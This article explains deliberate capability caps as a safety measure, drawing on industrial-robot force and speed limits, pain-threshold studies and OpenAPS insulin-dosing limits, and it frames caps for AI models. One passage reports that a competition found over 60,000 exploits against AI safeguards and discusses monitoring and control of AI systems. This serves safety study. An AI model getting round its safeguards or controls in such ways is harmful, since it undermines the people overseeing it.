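# Deliberate capability caps as a safety measure in autonomous systems

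## What it means to cap a machine's capability

OpenAPS is an open-source system that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Its original control software cannot order a bolus, a single dose of insulin delivered all at once. The designers left that ability out because a fault that kept repeating the order could deliver a lethal amount.

A capability cap is a limit on what a system can do, deliberately set below what its makers could build, for the sake of safety. Engineers have capped industrial robots, aircraft, drones, sedation machines, automated cars and weapons, and AI developers have begun to cap AI models. They usually do this because a more capable version would be harder to keep safe, or because nobody could yet show that it was safe.

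The definition excludes limits that the makers could not have exceeded and limits set for reasons other than safety. A robotic lawn mower that cannot climb stairs has no cap on climbing, because its makers never had a stair-climbing mower to hold back. A manufacturer that slows down a cheap printer to sell a more expensive one limits it deliberately, but not for safety. Motives can be mixed, since a speed limit that protects bystanders also saves battery, and it seems reasonable to count a limit as a cap if safety was a real part of the reason for it. The hardest condition to check is what the makers could have built. The best evidence is often a more capable version of the same product. OpenAPS is a clear case, because a later version of the software does give small boluses.

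### Measures that resemble a cap

A capability cap limits what a machine can do regardless of who operates it, while an access restriction only limits who may use it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, for example, lets a manufacturer restrict access by reserving certain functions of a machine for certain categories of operator. The machine can still do everything it could before when a qualified operator uses it.

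Training an AI model to refuse harmful requests leaves the ability in place, and a user who finds the right wording can often get at it. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, cites a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems then in use (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It also reports that developers' work on those safeguards has greatly increased the effort an attacker needs, so refusals are worth having. But a refusal depends on how the model interprets each request, whereas a cap is a limit, such as a maximum speed or a boundary, that someone outside the system can specify and test.

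Monitoring is closer to capping and overlaps with it. The glossary by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Singapore Consensus*, the first edition of the same document, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. A monitor that only keeps a log or sounds an alarm does not change what the system can do. If the monitor halts the machine whenever the machine reaches a fixed limit, it enforces a cap that is as reliable as the monitor itself.

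The last related practice is running a part below its rating so that it lasts. *MS ISO 12100:2012* (Standards Malaysia, 2012), the Malaysian edition of the international standard on machine safety, includes a version of this for ropes, chains and other parts whose reliability is critical. Designers must multiply the stress limits by "appropriate working coefficients", so that a rope carries only a fraction of the load that would break it. This protects against a part failing, whereas a capability cap addresses the danger that remains when every part works, such as a robot arm breaking someone's wrist. The two overlap in a crane, where a cautious limit for the rope also lowers the weight that the crane may lift, but their purpose generally distinguishes them.

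### Intrinsic and enforced caps

A cap on a machine's capability can be intrinsic or enforced. An intrinsic cap holds even if every safeguard fails, because the machine lacks the means to exceed it. For example, a toy car with a tiny motor cannot outrun a walking adult. An enforced cap relies on software, a monitor or a lock to limit a more capable machine, and it fails if that safeguard fails. An electronic speed limiter enforces such a cap on a lorry whose engine could push it well past the limit.

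Machine-safety engineers have long preferred limits that are built into the machine. The ISO standard sets out three steps, in a fixed order. Designers first remove hazards or reduce risks through the machine's design, for instance by keeping the force of a moving part too low to injure. They then add safeguards, such as guards and trip devices, for the risks that remain. Finally, they describe any risks still left to users in warnings and instructions. Standards Malaysia justifies this order on the practical grounds that measures inherent to the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. The European Union's regulation prescribes the same order.

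However, the standard's categories do not quite match the distinction between intrinsic and enforced caps. Its "inherently safe design" category includes control systems that keep a machine's range, speed, acceleration and load within safe values. A controller that holds a powerful motor to a low speed is part of the design, but it is still an enforced cap, because a fault or a software change can let the motor run at full speed. The standard therefore sets requirements for the controller that a small motor would make unnecessary. The probability of dangerous failures has to be sufficiently low, and users should not be able to reprogram the software. Where the application requires reprogramming, locks or passwords should restrict access to the safety-related code.

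Designers choose enforced caps mostly because an intrinsic cap removes the good uses of an ability along with the bad ones. The lorry needs its large engine to climb hills with a full load, and any engine strong enough to do that can also speed on the flat. An enforced cap can also vary with the situation. When a machine must run with a guard removed, the European regulation requires its mode selector to disable all other modes and allow hazardous functions only under reduced-risk conditions. The machine gets its ordinary range back afterwards.

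An intrinsic cap survives malfunction and casual tampering, but an owner with tools can still remove it, for example by fitting a larger motor. Whether a cap is intrinsic also depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Song and colleagues run into the same difficulty with an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, which one can treat either as part of the AI system or as a control around it. The original OpenAPS software has no bolus command, so the cap is intrinsic to the software, but the pump it drives can deliver a bolus, and patients order one at meals.

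### What a cap can limit

For AI systems, the most useful scheme has three dimensions and comes from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Generality is the breadth of tasks and conditions it can handle. Intelligence is how well it performs the cognitive tasks it takes on. The essay's diagram, which both editions of the Singapore Consensus reproduce, shows these as three overlapping circles, with AGI where all three overlap.

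The examples that Bengio and colleagues give show how the three come apart. (AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold.)

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| Hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | high | low | high |
| AGI | high | high | high |

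They regard AlphaFold and the mower as easy to control. They judge that the car also poses a negligible risk of loss of control, despite its high autonomy and superhuman skill, because it does nothing but drive. They argue that systems high on all three dimensions are the hardest to align or control.

Low generality helps so much partly because it makes a system more predictable. Aguirre points out that a strong chess program makes moves no human could foresee but does nothing except play chess. A general-purpose AI can also surprise its makers with the range of things it does. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues draw a related distinction between systems with a fixed repertoire of tasks and systems without one. An assessor can check each task in a fixed repertoire, but when there is none, any list of tests is a sample, and it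 is hard to know what the sample leaves out.

The dimensions are separable but not independent. Aguirre lists the abilities each one depends on, such as planning for autonomy and memory for intelligence, and says that an increase in one dimension usually comes with increases in others. A developer who wants a very intelligent system with little autonomy may therefore have to work to keep its autonomy low.

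The scheme also has a blind spot, which is ordinary injury. A robotic mower is easy to control and can still cut a foot, and the superhuman car weighs as much as any other car. Older engineering deals with this kind of harm by limiting physical quantities:

- Force. The ISO standard has designers keep the force of a moving part low enough that the part creates no mechanical hazard.
- Speed. The standard treats speed together with mass, because the two determine kinetic energy (½*mv*²). Halving the speed of an arm cuts the energy of a blow to a quarter; halving its mass cuts it only to a half. For most machines that a person steers on foot, the standard asks for a travelling speed compatible with walking.
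- Dose. Insulin is one example and radiation another. The standard's advice on radiation is to limit its power to the lowest level that lets the machine do its job.
- Place. A machine may have to stay inside a cell, below an altitude or on certain roads.
- Duration. Some controls run a machine only for as long as the operator keeps pressing. Time matters for software too: Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a system which runs for long periods without a reset has more time to drift from its specification, and that some adaptive systems need a limited life for that reason.

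These physical dimensions have close counterparts in AI. Bengio and colleagues count sandboxing, which confines an AI agent to a closed computing environment, as a way to limit autonomy. It looks more like a limit on place, because a sandboxed agent may still decide every step for itself but can reach fewer files, accounts and networks. Bengio and colleagues also recommend matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of the job, because people very often do not need the most capable model. The advice on radiation follows the same reasoning, but radiation, unlike intelligence, has a unit and an agreed way to measure it.

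Caps in mature sectors mostly limit the physical quantities above, or autonomy and scope. They seldom limit intelligence itself. The European Union's regulation, for example, covers machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn and which work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must also block changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine generates while learning. These control-system requirements amount to a legal cap on scope and place, but they don't limit how intelligent the software may be.

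This pattern probably has three explanations. Inspectors can measure force, speed and position, but they have no comparable scale for competence. A machine injures people through its physical effects, so limiting those effects works whatever the cause of the error. And more competence is usually welcome in a narrow machine, because a car that recognises pedestrians better is safer. The last two reasons apply less clearly to a general-purpose system that acts mainly through text and code. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, which would restrain intelligence through a quantity that regulators can count. Older engineering fields offer few direct precedents for such a cap.

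### Four questions to ask of any cap

Some caps are meant to prevent a specific accident that designers could describe in advance, as with the repeated bolus. Others are adopted because designers cannot show more generally that the stronger version is safe, or because of pressure from a regulator, an insurer or a worried public. The motive matters later because a cap adopted for lack of evidence has a natural end point when the evidence arrives, while one based on a permanent physical fact, such as how much force a hand can bear, has none.

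A usable specification of a capability cap names a quantity, a limit and the conditions under which the limit applies. An inspector can test whether a machine's speed is "compatible with walking speed", even though that is looser than a figure in metres per second, but cannot test a promise that a system will not be "too powerful".

The user, the owner, the manufacturer, a regulator or an intruder might be able to lift a cap, and those authorized to lift it may differ from those who actually can. Programmable electronics widen this group because, according to the ISO standard, they add ways to defeat a protective measure, particularly where safety-related functions share a system with other functions or where technicians have remote access. The European regulation requires machines to be protected against tampering and to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate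 or not.

Customers, competitors and opponents may all have reasons to want a cap loosened or removed. Under the ISO standard, designers should estimate that pressure beforehand and expect it when, for example, a measure slows production, is hard to use, or seems unsuitable to the people affected by it. A cap can stop holding because someone breaks it, someone works around it, or the body in charge openly raises the limit. Only in the last case is there likely to be a public explanation. According to the standard, the absence of accidents does not guarantee that the risk is low, and a clean safety record is weak evidence for a cap that nobody has yet had a reason to defeat.

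## Industrial robots: limits on force and speed

A conventional industrial robot swings a heavy arm along a programmed path, and for decades most could not detect a person in the way. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) opens with the best-known early accident, in which a parts-retrieving robot killed a worker, Robert Williams, at a Ford factory in Michigan on 25 January 1979.

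Industrial robots were usually fenced off. According to EWI's *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018), some form of guarding was the only way to make a robot safe under older standards, and an operator who wanted to go in had to remove the guard, which stopped the machine. A fence does not limit the robot's speed or strength, and it prevents a robot and a person from working on the same part together. In 2016, ISO published a specification for shared work, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, which engineers usually call ISO/TS 15066. The motive, according to its introduction, was that many operations that need human intervention often cannot be automated, because robot systems traditionally keep people out while the robot is active.

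Removing the fences around industrial robots meant accepting that robots would sometimes touch people, so engineers had to limit the harm a touch could do. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something else. The severity of a blow depends largely on the arm's speed and mass, while the main danger in clamping is the force the motors can sustain. A sharp edge makes both kinds of contact worse by concentrating the force on a small area, so ISO's specification limits pressure as well as force.

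### Class I and Class II

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the finished application, with its tool, workpiece and surroundings. A revision of both parts appeared in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet all of these limits:

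- Its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg.
- Its tool can travel at most 250 mm per second.
- It can press with at most 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, stress that the manufacturer has to judge these figures by the arm's maximum capability "without being limited by robot or safety functions". A strong arm that software holds to 250 mm per second therefore does not qualify for Class I. The cap is intrinsic to the arm, and it is low. Even if all 10 kg moved at full speed, the arm would have about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, the same as a small apple that falls 30 cm.

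Every other robot belongs to Class II, including most of the lightweight arms sold for work beside people. Safety functions, which are parts of the control system whose failure would raise the risk, impose the limits on these robots. According to IBF Solutions, a mandatory reduced-speed function must hold the speed to 250 mm per second or less. Class I has the same speed limit, but there it is the fastest the motors can move the robot rather than a setting.

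Safety settings can be changed, usually by the integrator, the company that fits the robot with tools and installs it, within the manufacturer's instructions. KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), by an expert in the field, adds that intruders are now a concern too. Where unauthorized access could create a safety risk, the parts of the control system that can change safety settings generally have to meet a higher security level than the rest.

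### How reliable an enforced limit has to be

Engineers grade safety functions from performance level a to e, according to how often a dangerous failure is likely. A dangerous failure means that the limit would not work if someone needed it, whether or not anyone is hurt. Class II robots need level d, while Class I robots need only level b.

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the robot to its limits | Its own mass, motors and gearing | Safety functions in the control system |
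| Performance level of safety functions | At least b | d |
| Dangerous failures per hour | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻⁶, or below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ with the simpler design |

The figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ is new. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the previous edition required level d and a category 3 architecture, in which a single fault does not disable the function. The 2025 edition also accepts a simpler architecture if the manufacturer can show a failure rate below that figure, which is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock at that rate would have about four such failures a year, compared with nearly 90 at the ceiling for level b.

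The difference is reasonable because little depends on a Class I robot's safety functions. If one fails, the arm still cannot press harder than 50 N. A Class II robot whose speed limit fails may be able to move several times faster. Class I robots therefore face what KANBrief calls "much lower requirements", and their manufacturers need less redundancy and monitoring. Ferraro and colleagues note that a single channel without any monitoring can reach level b.

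The choice of tool may cancel this saving, however. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group on industrial robots, says that a "wimpy" robot handling a knife still needs proper guarding. Ferraro and colleagues give an example of what this means for reliability. If an integrator builds a protective stop from the arm's own stop at level b and a gripper's stop at level c, in series, the combination can be rated no higher than level b unless the individual failure rates are known. That is too low for a high-risk job, so the integrator must add an independent safety function or ask for a better robot. They point out that the standard does not identify which Class I robots can easily take such an upgrade.

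This is also why ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 edition. ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on what the arm carries and where it stands.

### Where the force limits come from

The limits for contact are based on the onset of pain. ETF Trends reports that early drafts of ISO/TS 15066 used the onset of injury instead, and that the later change made the permitted speeds much lower.

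The older limits were based on little data. *Pain threshold map*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes them as the product of literature studies and random laboratory tests. To replace them, the medical faculty at the University of Mainz tested about 100 people at 29 points on the body between 2011 and 2014. The researchers fixed each volunteer in a rig and pressed a metal plunger, 14 mm square with rounded edges, against the chosen point. They increased the force by 2 to 5 N per second until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful. The tests produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

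The Mainz study covered only slow squeezing. For impacts, ISO/TS 15066 doubles the permitted force, except on the skull, forehead and face. Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* that the specification's impact limits came from literature surveys. In their own experiment, they struck 37 young men on the shoulder and thigh and found that sharper surfaces typically caused pain at a lower force. A single limit for each body part may therefore not suit robots of every shape.

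Fraunhofer IFF (2021), an applied research institute, carried out a larger study of both kinds of contact in Magdeburg, in stages from 2015 to 2019, for a German accident insurer. It tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. Doctors ruled out the neck muscle because a blow there might have affected important nerves. A plunger applied the squeezing and a weighted pendulum delivered the blows, which became gradually faster until the volunteer reported pain. Nobody was injured. Pain thresholds differed between men and women in some parts of the body. The doubling rule for blows was a rough average. With a blunt surface, the limit for a blow was 1.1 to 2.7 times the limit for a squeeze, depending on the part of the body.

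The new results broadly agree with ISO/TS 15066 for the hand but not for the chest. The specification allows 280 N for a blow to either, while the Magdeburg researchers propose 250 N for the back of the hand and 110 N for the breastbone. They also propose a limit of 40 N for squeezing the jaw muscle, which is less than the 50 N that a Class I robot may exert. Ferraro and colleagues, working from the Mainz data, had described 50 N as below the pain limit everywhere on the body.

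Some of the Mainz pressure values also look doubtful. When the Magdeburg team repeated that procedure on eleven people, most of the thresholds were far lower. The threshold for the abdomen was 49 N per square centimetre in Magdeburg and 335 in Mainz. Eleven people is a small group, but the Mainz figure is also hard to reconcile with the total force of 36 N that the Mainz team reported for the same spot.

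Most people would feel slight pain from contact at these limits. Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, reports that the limits are based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold, so three people in four have a threshold below them. Early studies, including one small pilot, suggest that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force at which pain begins. If that holds for the chest, the current limit of 280 N would hurt most people but probably leave no bruise.

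### From a force to a speed

A controller needs to know how fast it may move before any contact has occurred, so ISO/TS 15066 converts the force limit into a speed limit. Its model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the derivation:

1. A robot with effective mass m₁ and speed v strikes a resting body part with effective mass m₂. The tissue compresses until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂).
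2. Up to that moment the pair has lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) is their reduced mass. The tissue has absorbed this energy.
3. A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Equating the two energies, with F at its limit, gives the maximum speed:

vₘₐₓ = Fₘₐₓ / √(μk)

What happens after the moment of greatest compression makes no difference, since the force has already peaked.

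*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the human body. The specification calculates a robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) puts the moving mass of the KUKA iiwa, a widely used arm, at about 20 kg, so its effective mass without a payload is about 10 kg.

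For a hand, m₂ is 0.6 kg and k is 75,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 0.57 kg, and a force limit of 280 N gives a maximum speed of 1.36 m/s. For a chest, m₂ is 40 kg and k is 25,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 8 kg, and the same force limit gives a maximum speed of 0.63 m/s. The chest has the lower speed limit even though it is softer, because it is too heavy to be knocked aside before the force builds up, as a hand is.

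The table also includes the face and the case in which the body part has no room to recoil. For that case, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m₂ as infinite, so that μ equals the robot's effective mass, and using the limit for squeezing, which is lower.

| Body part | Force limit, blow / squeeze | Maximum speed, free to recoil | Maximum speed, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N / 140 N | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
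| Chest | 280 N / 140 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Face | 65 N / 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

A robot's speed limit needs to be more than eight times lower for a trapped hand than for a free one. ISO/TS 15066 only partly corrects for this, because it halves the permitted force but still treats the hand as free to move. This gives a limit of 0.68 m/s, about four times the table's figure for a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk of clamping, particularly for the neck, hands and arms.

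Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so an error in the pain data changes the speed cap in the same proportion. With the Magdeburg value of 110 N for the breastbone, the speed limit for contact with a chest that is free to move falls from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s.

A robot at the limits of Class I has an effective mass of 5 kg and a speed of 0.25 m/s. If it struck a face, the formula predicts a peak force of about 105 N, well over the 65 N allowed. Class I has its own force limit of 50 N, but Ferraro and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how hard the arm can clamp someone, so it does not prevent such an impact. The actual force would probably be lower than predicted, because the specification's rule tends to overstate a robot's effective mass. Still, Class I membership alone does not seem to guarantee that a robot meets the contact limits for the head.

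### Pressure to go faster

These limits slow robots considerably. Zanella and colleagues calculated them for another common arm, the Franka Emika Panda. If the system cannot detect which part of the body the arm might hit, the limit has to be set for the face, at 0.15 m/s. Allowing for clamping as well lowers the limit to 0.10 m/s, at which the arm takes ten seconds to travel a metre. A system that could reliably recognise an arm or torso with room to recoil could run more than ten times as fast. Most industrial installations do not attempt this, partly because the sensing is not mature and partly because many smaller firms prefer something simple and cheap. Factories that judge a robot by how many parts it handles per hour therefore have a reason to want a looser cap.

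An earlier edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2006) let a robot work beside people if it kept to any one of three fixed limits: a speed of 250 mm per second, a static force of 150 N or a power of 80 watts. The 2011 edition dropped the force and power figures and left the limits to a risk assessment of each application. The later body table suggests why a single force limit was unsatisfactory. A limit of 150 N is more than double the table's limit for the face and well below the 220 N allowed for a thigh, and it is the same whether the contact surface is a padded arm or the edge of a bracket. The change made more work for manufacturers and integrators, who had to justify their own figures. Class I partly reverses the change by restoring fixed limits, but the force limit is a third of the old one and a robot must now meet all the limits at once.

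Some researchers try to raise the permitted speed by changing the other terms in the formula. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. This lowers its calculated effective mass and raises its permitted speed. The robot still complies with the specification, but the lower effective mass depends on software. If the controller failed in mid-movement, any collision with a person would involve the arm's full mass at the higher speed.

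A more widely accepted remedy in industry is speed-and-separation monitoring. Scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows the robot as that distance shrinks, so that it can always stop before contact. When nobody is near, the robot may run at full speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most force-limiting methods, by contrast, slow the robot even when people are far away, because they assume that contact is always possible. Some systems combine the two approaches, monitoring distance while people are far away and switching to the contact limits when someone comes close.

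This arrangement keeps the cap on harmful contact but applies it only when needed, so safety depends on detecting people. A robot limited to 0.1 m/s is slow whether or not it detects anyone, whereas a monitored robot that misses a person may hit them at full speed. Standards therefore call for high reliability. By default, a protective stop must meet performance level d, the same level as the reduced-speed function.

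### What the 2025 revision kept

ISO's 2016 specification gave its values for power and force limiting in an informative annex, which offers guidance but does not impose requirements. ISO noted at the time that the values were "expected to evolve in future editions". Zanella and colleagues report that, nine years later, the revised Part 2 adopted the contact limits and the methods behind them unchanged.

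That the limits did not change is some evidence that the cap is durable. Commercial pressure for speed did not raise them, but the Magdeburg results did not lower them either, although the institute's tests had ended years before. The available documents don't explain why. One plausible reason is that speed-and-separation monitoring gave factories another way to get the speed they wanted, so fewer had reason to contest the contact limits.

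Elsewhere the revision became stricter. KANBrief reports that it removed an option, allowed in earlier editions, to run a robot manually at high speed with some protective devices switched off to watch the process. The approach is also spreading beyond robots. ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* proposes limits on force, pressure and energy for contact with the moving parts of machinery in general.

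### Walking robots

Walking robots are a harder case because the older limits assume that a robot can be stopped safely. If something goes wrong with an arm bolted to the floor, the controller can usually stop it and hold it with brakes. A two-legged robot needs power and active control to stay upright, so switching it off may make it fall on someone. Slowing its limbs would not reduce the energy of that fall. A 50 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 245 joules, nearly 800 times the maximum energy of a Class I arm.

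In its proposal for a new standard, ISO says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that self-balancing machines are already in use at industrial sites. The classes in ISO 10218 also offer little help with these risks, because a manufacturer must include the weight of a moving base when classifying a robot, which puts most mobile robots in Class II.

The planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is at the committee draft stage. It covers robots that balance on legs or wheels in workplaces closed to the public. According to its published abstract, it will deal with all significant hazards, but the abstract gives no figure for force, speed or mass, so it is too early to say whether walking robots will get anything comparable to Class I. Existing contact limits could presumably apply to their arms, because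 a person's hand can tolerate the same force whatever strikes it. A fall would need a different kind of limit, perhaps on the robot's weight and height or on how close it may come to people.

Novanta, a supplier that takes part in drafting the standard, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That schedule would put publication in 2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a review of five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published when the review was written. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for a year or more, manufacturers in Europe will probably have to show that their walking robots are safe without an agreed numerical limit to design to.

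## Limits sized to what a person can undo: insulin dosing and aircraft trim

Contact limits for robots depend on how much force a body can bear, but designers can also size a cap by how much a person can undo. A capped system is recoverable if someone can still reverse the worst it can do within the cap, so designers who want this first work out what a person can reverse and then set the limit to match. The developers of OpenAPS did this when they first let software control an insulin pump. Boeing increased the authority of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX on the assumption that pilots would reverse any mistake it made, and 346 people died in two crashes.

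### Insulin that food can offset

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a pump that infuses insulin slowly on a daily schedule, at what is called the basal rate, and they order an extra dose, a bolus, when they eat. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make it dangerously low within hours. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, but a patient whose glucose is falling can eat sugar, and OpenAPS notes that people on standard treatment already have to do this every day or two.

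OpenAPS runs on a small computer outside the pump. Every five minutes it reads the glucose sensor and, if necessary, sets a temporary basal rate on the pump, typically for 30 minutes. The pump then returns to its normal schedule, so if the computer's battery dies or the radio link fails, the patient is soon back on ordinary pump therapy.

The original control software, oref0, has two founding constraints, the first of which is a ban on boluses. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often boluses can be given, so the pump would not stop a repeated order. Temporary rates don't add up as boluses do. If the software orders 3 units (U) per hour ten times in a row, the pump still runs at 3 U/h, only for slightly longer.

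The second constraint is that oref0 must not deliver insulin faster than the patient can easily counteract by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. OpenAPS turns this into a number by limiting the temporary rate to the lowest of three figures:

- the maximum temporary rate set on the pump
- 3 times the highest rate in the patient's daily schedule
- 4 times the rate scheduled for the current time

Suppose the pump's maximum is 4 U/h, the highest scheduled rate is 1.2 U/h and the current one is 0.8 U/h. The cap is the lowest of three limits: the pump's maximum (4 U/h), three times the highest scheduled rate (3.6 U/h) and four times the current rate (3.2 U/h). In 30 minutes at 3.2 U/h, the pump delivers 1.6 U, which is 1.2 U more than the normal schedule. A patient who needs one unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate could offset the excess with 12 g, about the amount in a small glass of orange juice.

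The fourfold limit is the lower of the two whenever the scheduled rate is below three-quarters of the day's highest, so it applies during the hours when the patient needs little insulin. The threefold limit applies near the daily peak. Both limits scale with the patient's dose, so a child on a quarter of an adult's dose gets a quarter of the adult's cap. They also scale with any error in the schedule, so if someone has programmed every rate at twice what the patient needs, both limits are twice as high as they should be.

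The pump enforces its own maximum by not carrying out any command above it. If a bug made OpenAPS miscalculate both multiples, the patient in the example could still get no more than 4 U/h. The excess over 30 minutes would then be 1.6 U, which 16 g of carbohydrate would offset. Patients who set the pump's maximum far above their needs lose most of this protection.

OpenAPS claims that even if the system malfunctioned in the worst possible way, a patient could completely prevent harm by eating. That seems too strong, because the cap limits how fast insulin is delivered but not the total over a night. If a fault held the example patient at 3.2 U/h through eight hours of sleep, the excess would reach 19.2 U, which would take 192 g of carbohydrate to offset. The patient would have to wake up first, so in practice the remedy depends on a glucose alarm or a relative watching the readings remotely.

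Other parts of the software make such a night less likely. OpenAPS stops insulin when glucose is low and not recovering. It also estimates the insulin on board, meaning insulin delivered but yet to act, and limits how much it may add to the patient's own boluses. This limit starts at zero, so a new user's system can withhold insulin and later replace what it withheld, but it cannot treat high glucose until the user raises the limit. However, these protections run on the same computer where the fault they are meant to catch would occur.

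### From no boluses to small ones

The cap was most limiting at mealtimes. The patient in the example would need 6 U of insulin for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. At 2.4 U/h above schedule, oref0 would take two and a half hours to deliver that dose, and even fast-acting insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect. Users therefore still had to count carbohydrates and order a bolus. Systems that automate the background supply but leave meals to the user are known as hybrid closed loops.

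Users wanted software that would take over more of this work, so the developers wrote an extension, oref1, that can order small boluses, called supermicroboluses, by itself. Diabettech's *Understanding SMB and oref1* traces the name to the "super bolus", in which a patient takes background insulin due over the next few hours all at once. Before each small dose, oref1 sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range even if the patient absorbs no more of the meal. It orders the dose only after confirming that the pump is running at zero.

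Under oref0, the patient offset excess insulin by eating, whereas under oref1 the pump offsets it by withholding insulin. The pump receives the order to withhold before the order to dose, so the correction is already under way if the radio link fails just after a bolus. The stated aim of oref1 is never to deliver more insulin than it can safely withhold.

The original objection to boluses was that repeated orders accumulate, and OpenAPS answers it with a series of checks on what the pump has already delivered:

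1. The software reads the level in the pump's reservoir and then the full history of doses.
2. It calculates the dose and notes what the reservoir level should be when the dose begins.
3. Immediately before dosing, it checks the reservoir again and confirms that no other bolus is in progress.

An out-of-date recommendation should fail at the last step, because the reservoir would no longer match. Some users own more than one controller, and the same check guards against two of them dosing the same patient.

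Each dose also has a maximum size. According to OpenAPS's *oref1 (super advanced features)*, a guide for users, the maximum is the lowest of 30 minutes' worth of the current basal rate, half of the insulin the patient still requires, and the amount left under the user's ceiling on insulin on board. For the patient at 0.8 U/h, the first limit is 0.4 U, which the pump can make up for by staying at zero for half an hour. The reference design sets the second limit at a third of the requirement, so that if two controllers dosed at almost the same moment, the patient would get two-thirds of the insulin needed. With a limit of half, the two doses would deliver all of it and leave no margin for an overestimate.

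These limits alone don't cap the total dose. A dose of 0.4 U every five minutes comes to 4.8 U/h, 50% more than the oref0 cap for the same patient. The software keeps the doses from adding up by counting each one and recalculating the requirement. The ban on boluses worked even if the software's count was wrong, but the new arrangement depends on the count being right. In the terms used for robots, an enforced cap on the software replaced an intrinsic one.

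OpenAPS compensated by restricting when the feature works and for whom. The reference design keeps it active only while a meal is still affecting glucose, so the system goes back to oref0 behaviour overnight. The user guide tells people to run oref0 for more than two weeks first, and to check their settings with a tuning program. The software turns the feature off when the basal rate is below 0.3 U/h, because the smallest dose it can give is 0.1 U, which is a lot for someone who needs so little insulin.

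OpenAPS reports that in real-world use, oref1 has been at least as safe as the most advanced version of oref0 on low glucose, and better at preventing high glucose after meals. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own summary and includes no figures. The users were also willing to build their own medical device and watch it closely, so the result may not hold for patients who want to think about their diabetes less.

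### What users did with the new freedom

AndroidAPS is an app that uses the same algorithms. Its *Key AAPS features* still gives 3 and 4 as the default multiples for the temporary rate and advises users not to change them, but the app now also sets absolute ceilings of 2 U/h for a child, 5 for a teenager and 10 for most adults. If the patient in the earlier example were a child, the cap would be 2 U/h instead of 3.2.

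The limits on small boluses have loosened more. Users can turn on a setting that allows these boluses at any hour, whether or not they have eaten. They can also raise the maximum size of a dose from 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin. AndroidAPS recommends, but does not enforce, a ceiling of 90 minutes, because beyond that the pump might not be able to compensate for falling glucose by withholding insulin. At a basal rate of 0.8 U/h, a 90-minute limit allows a single dose of up to 1.2 U, which would take an hour and a half without basal insulin to offset. An experimental algorithm in the app's development builds can multiply the usual size limit by up to five.

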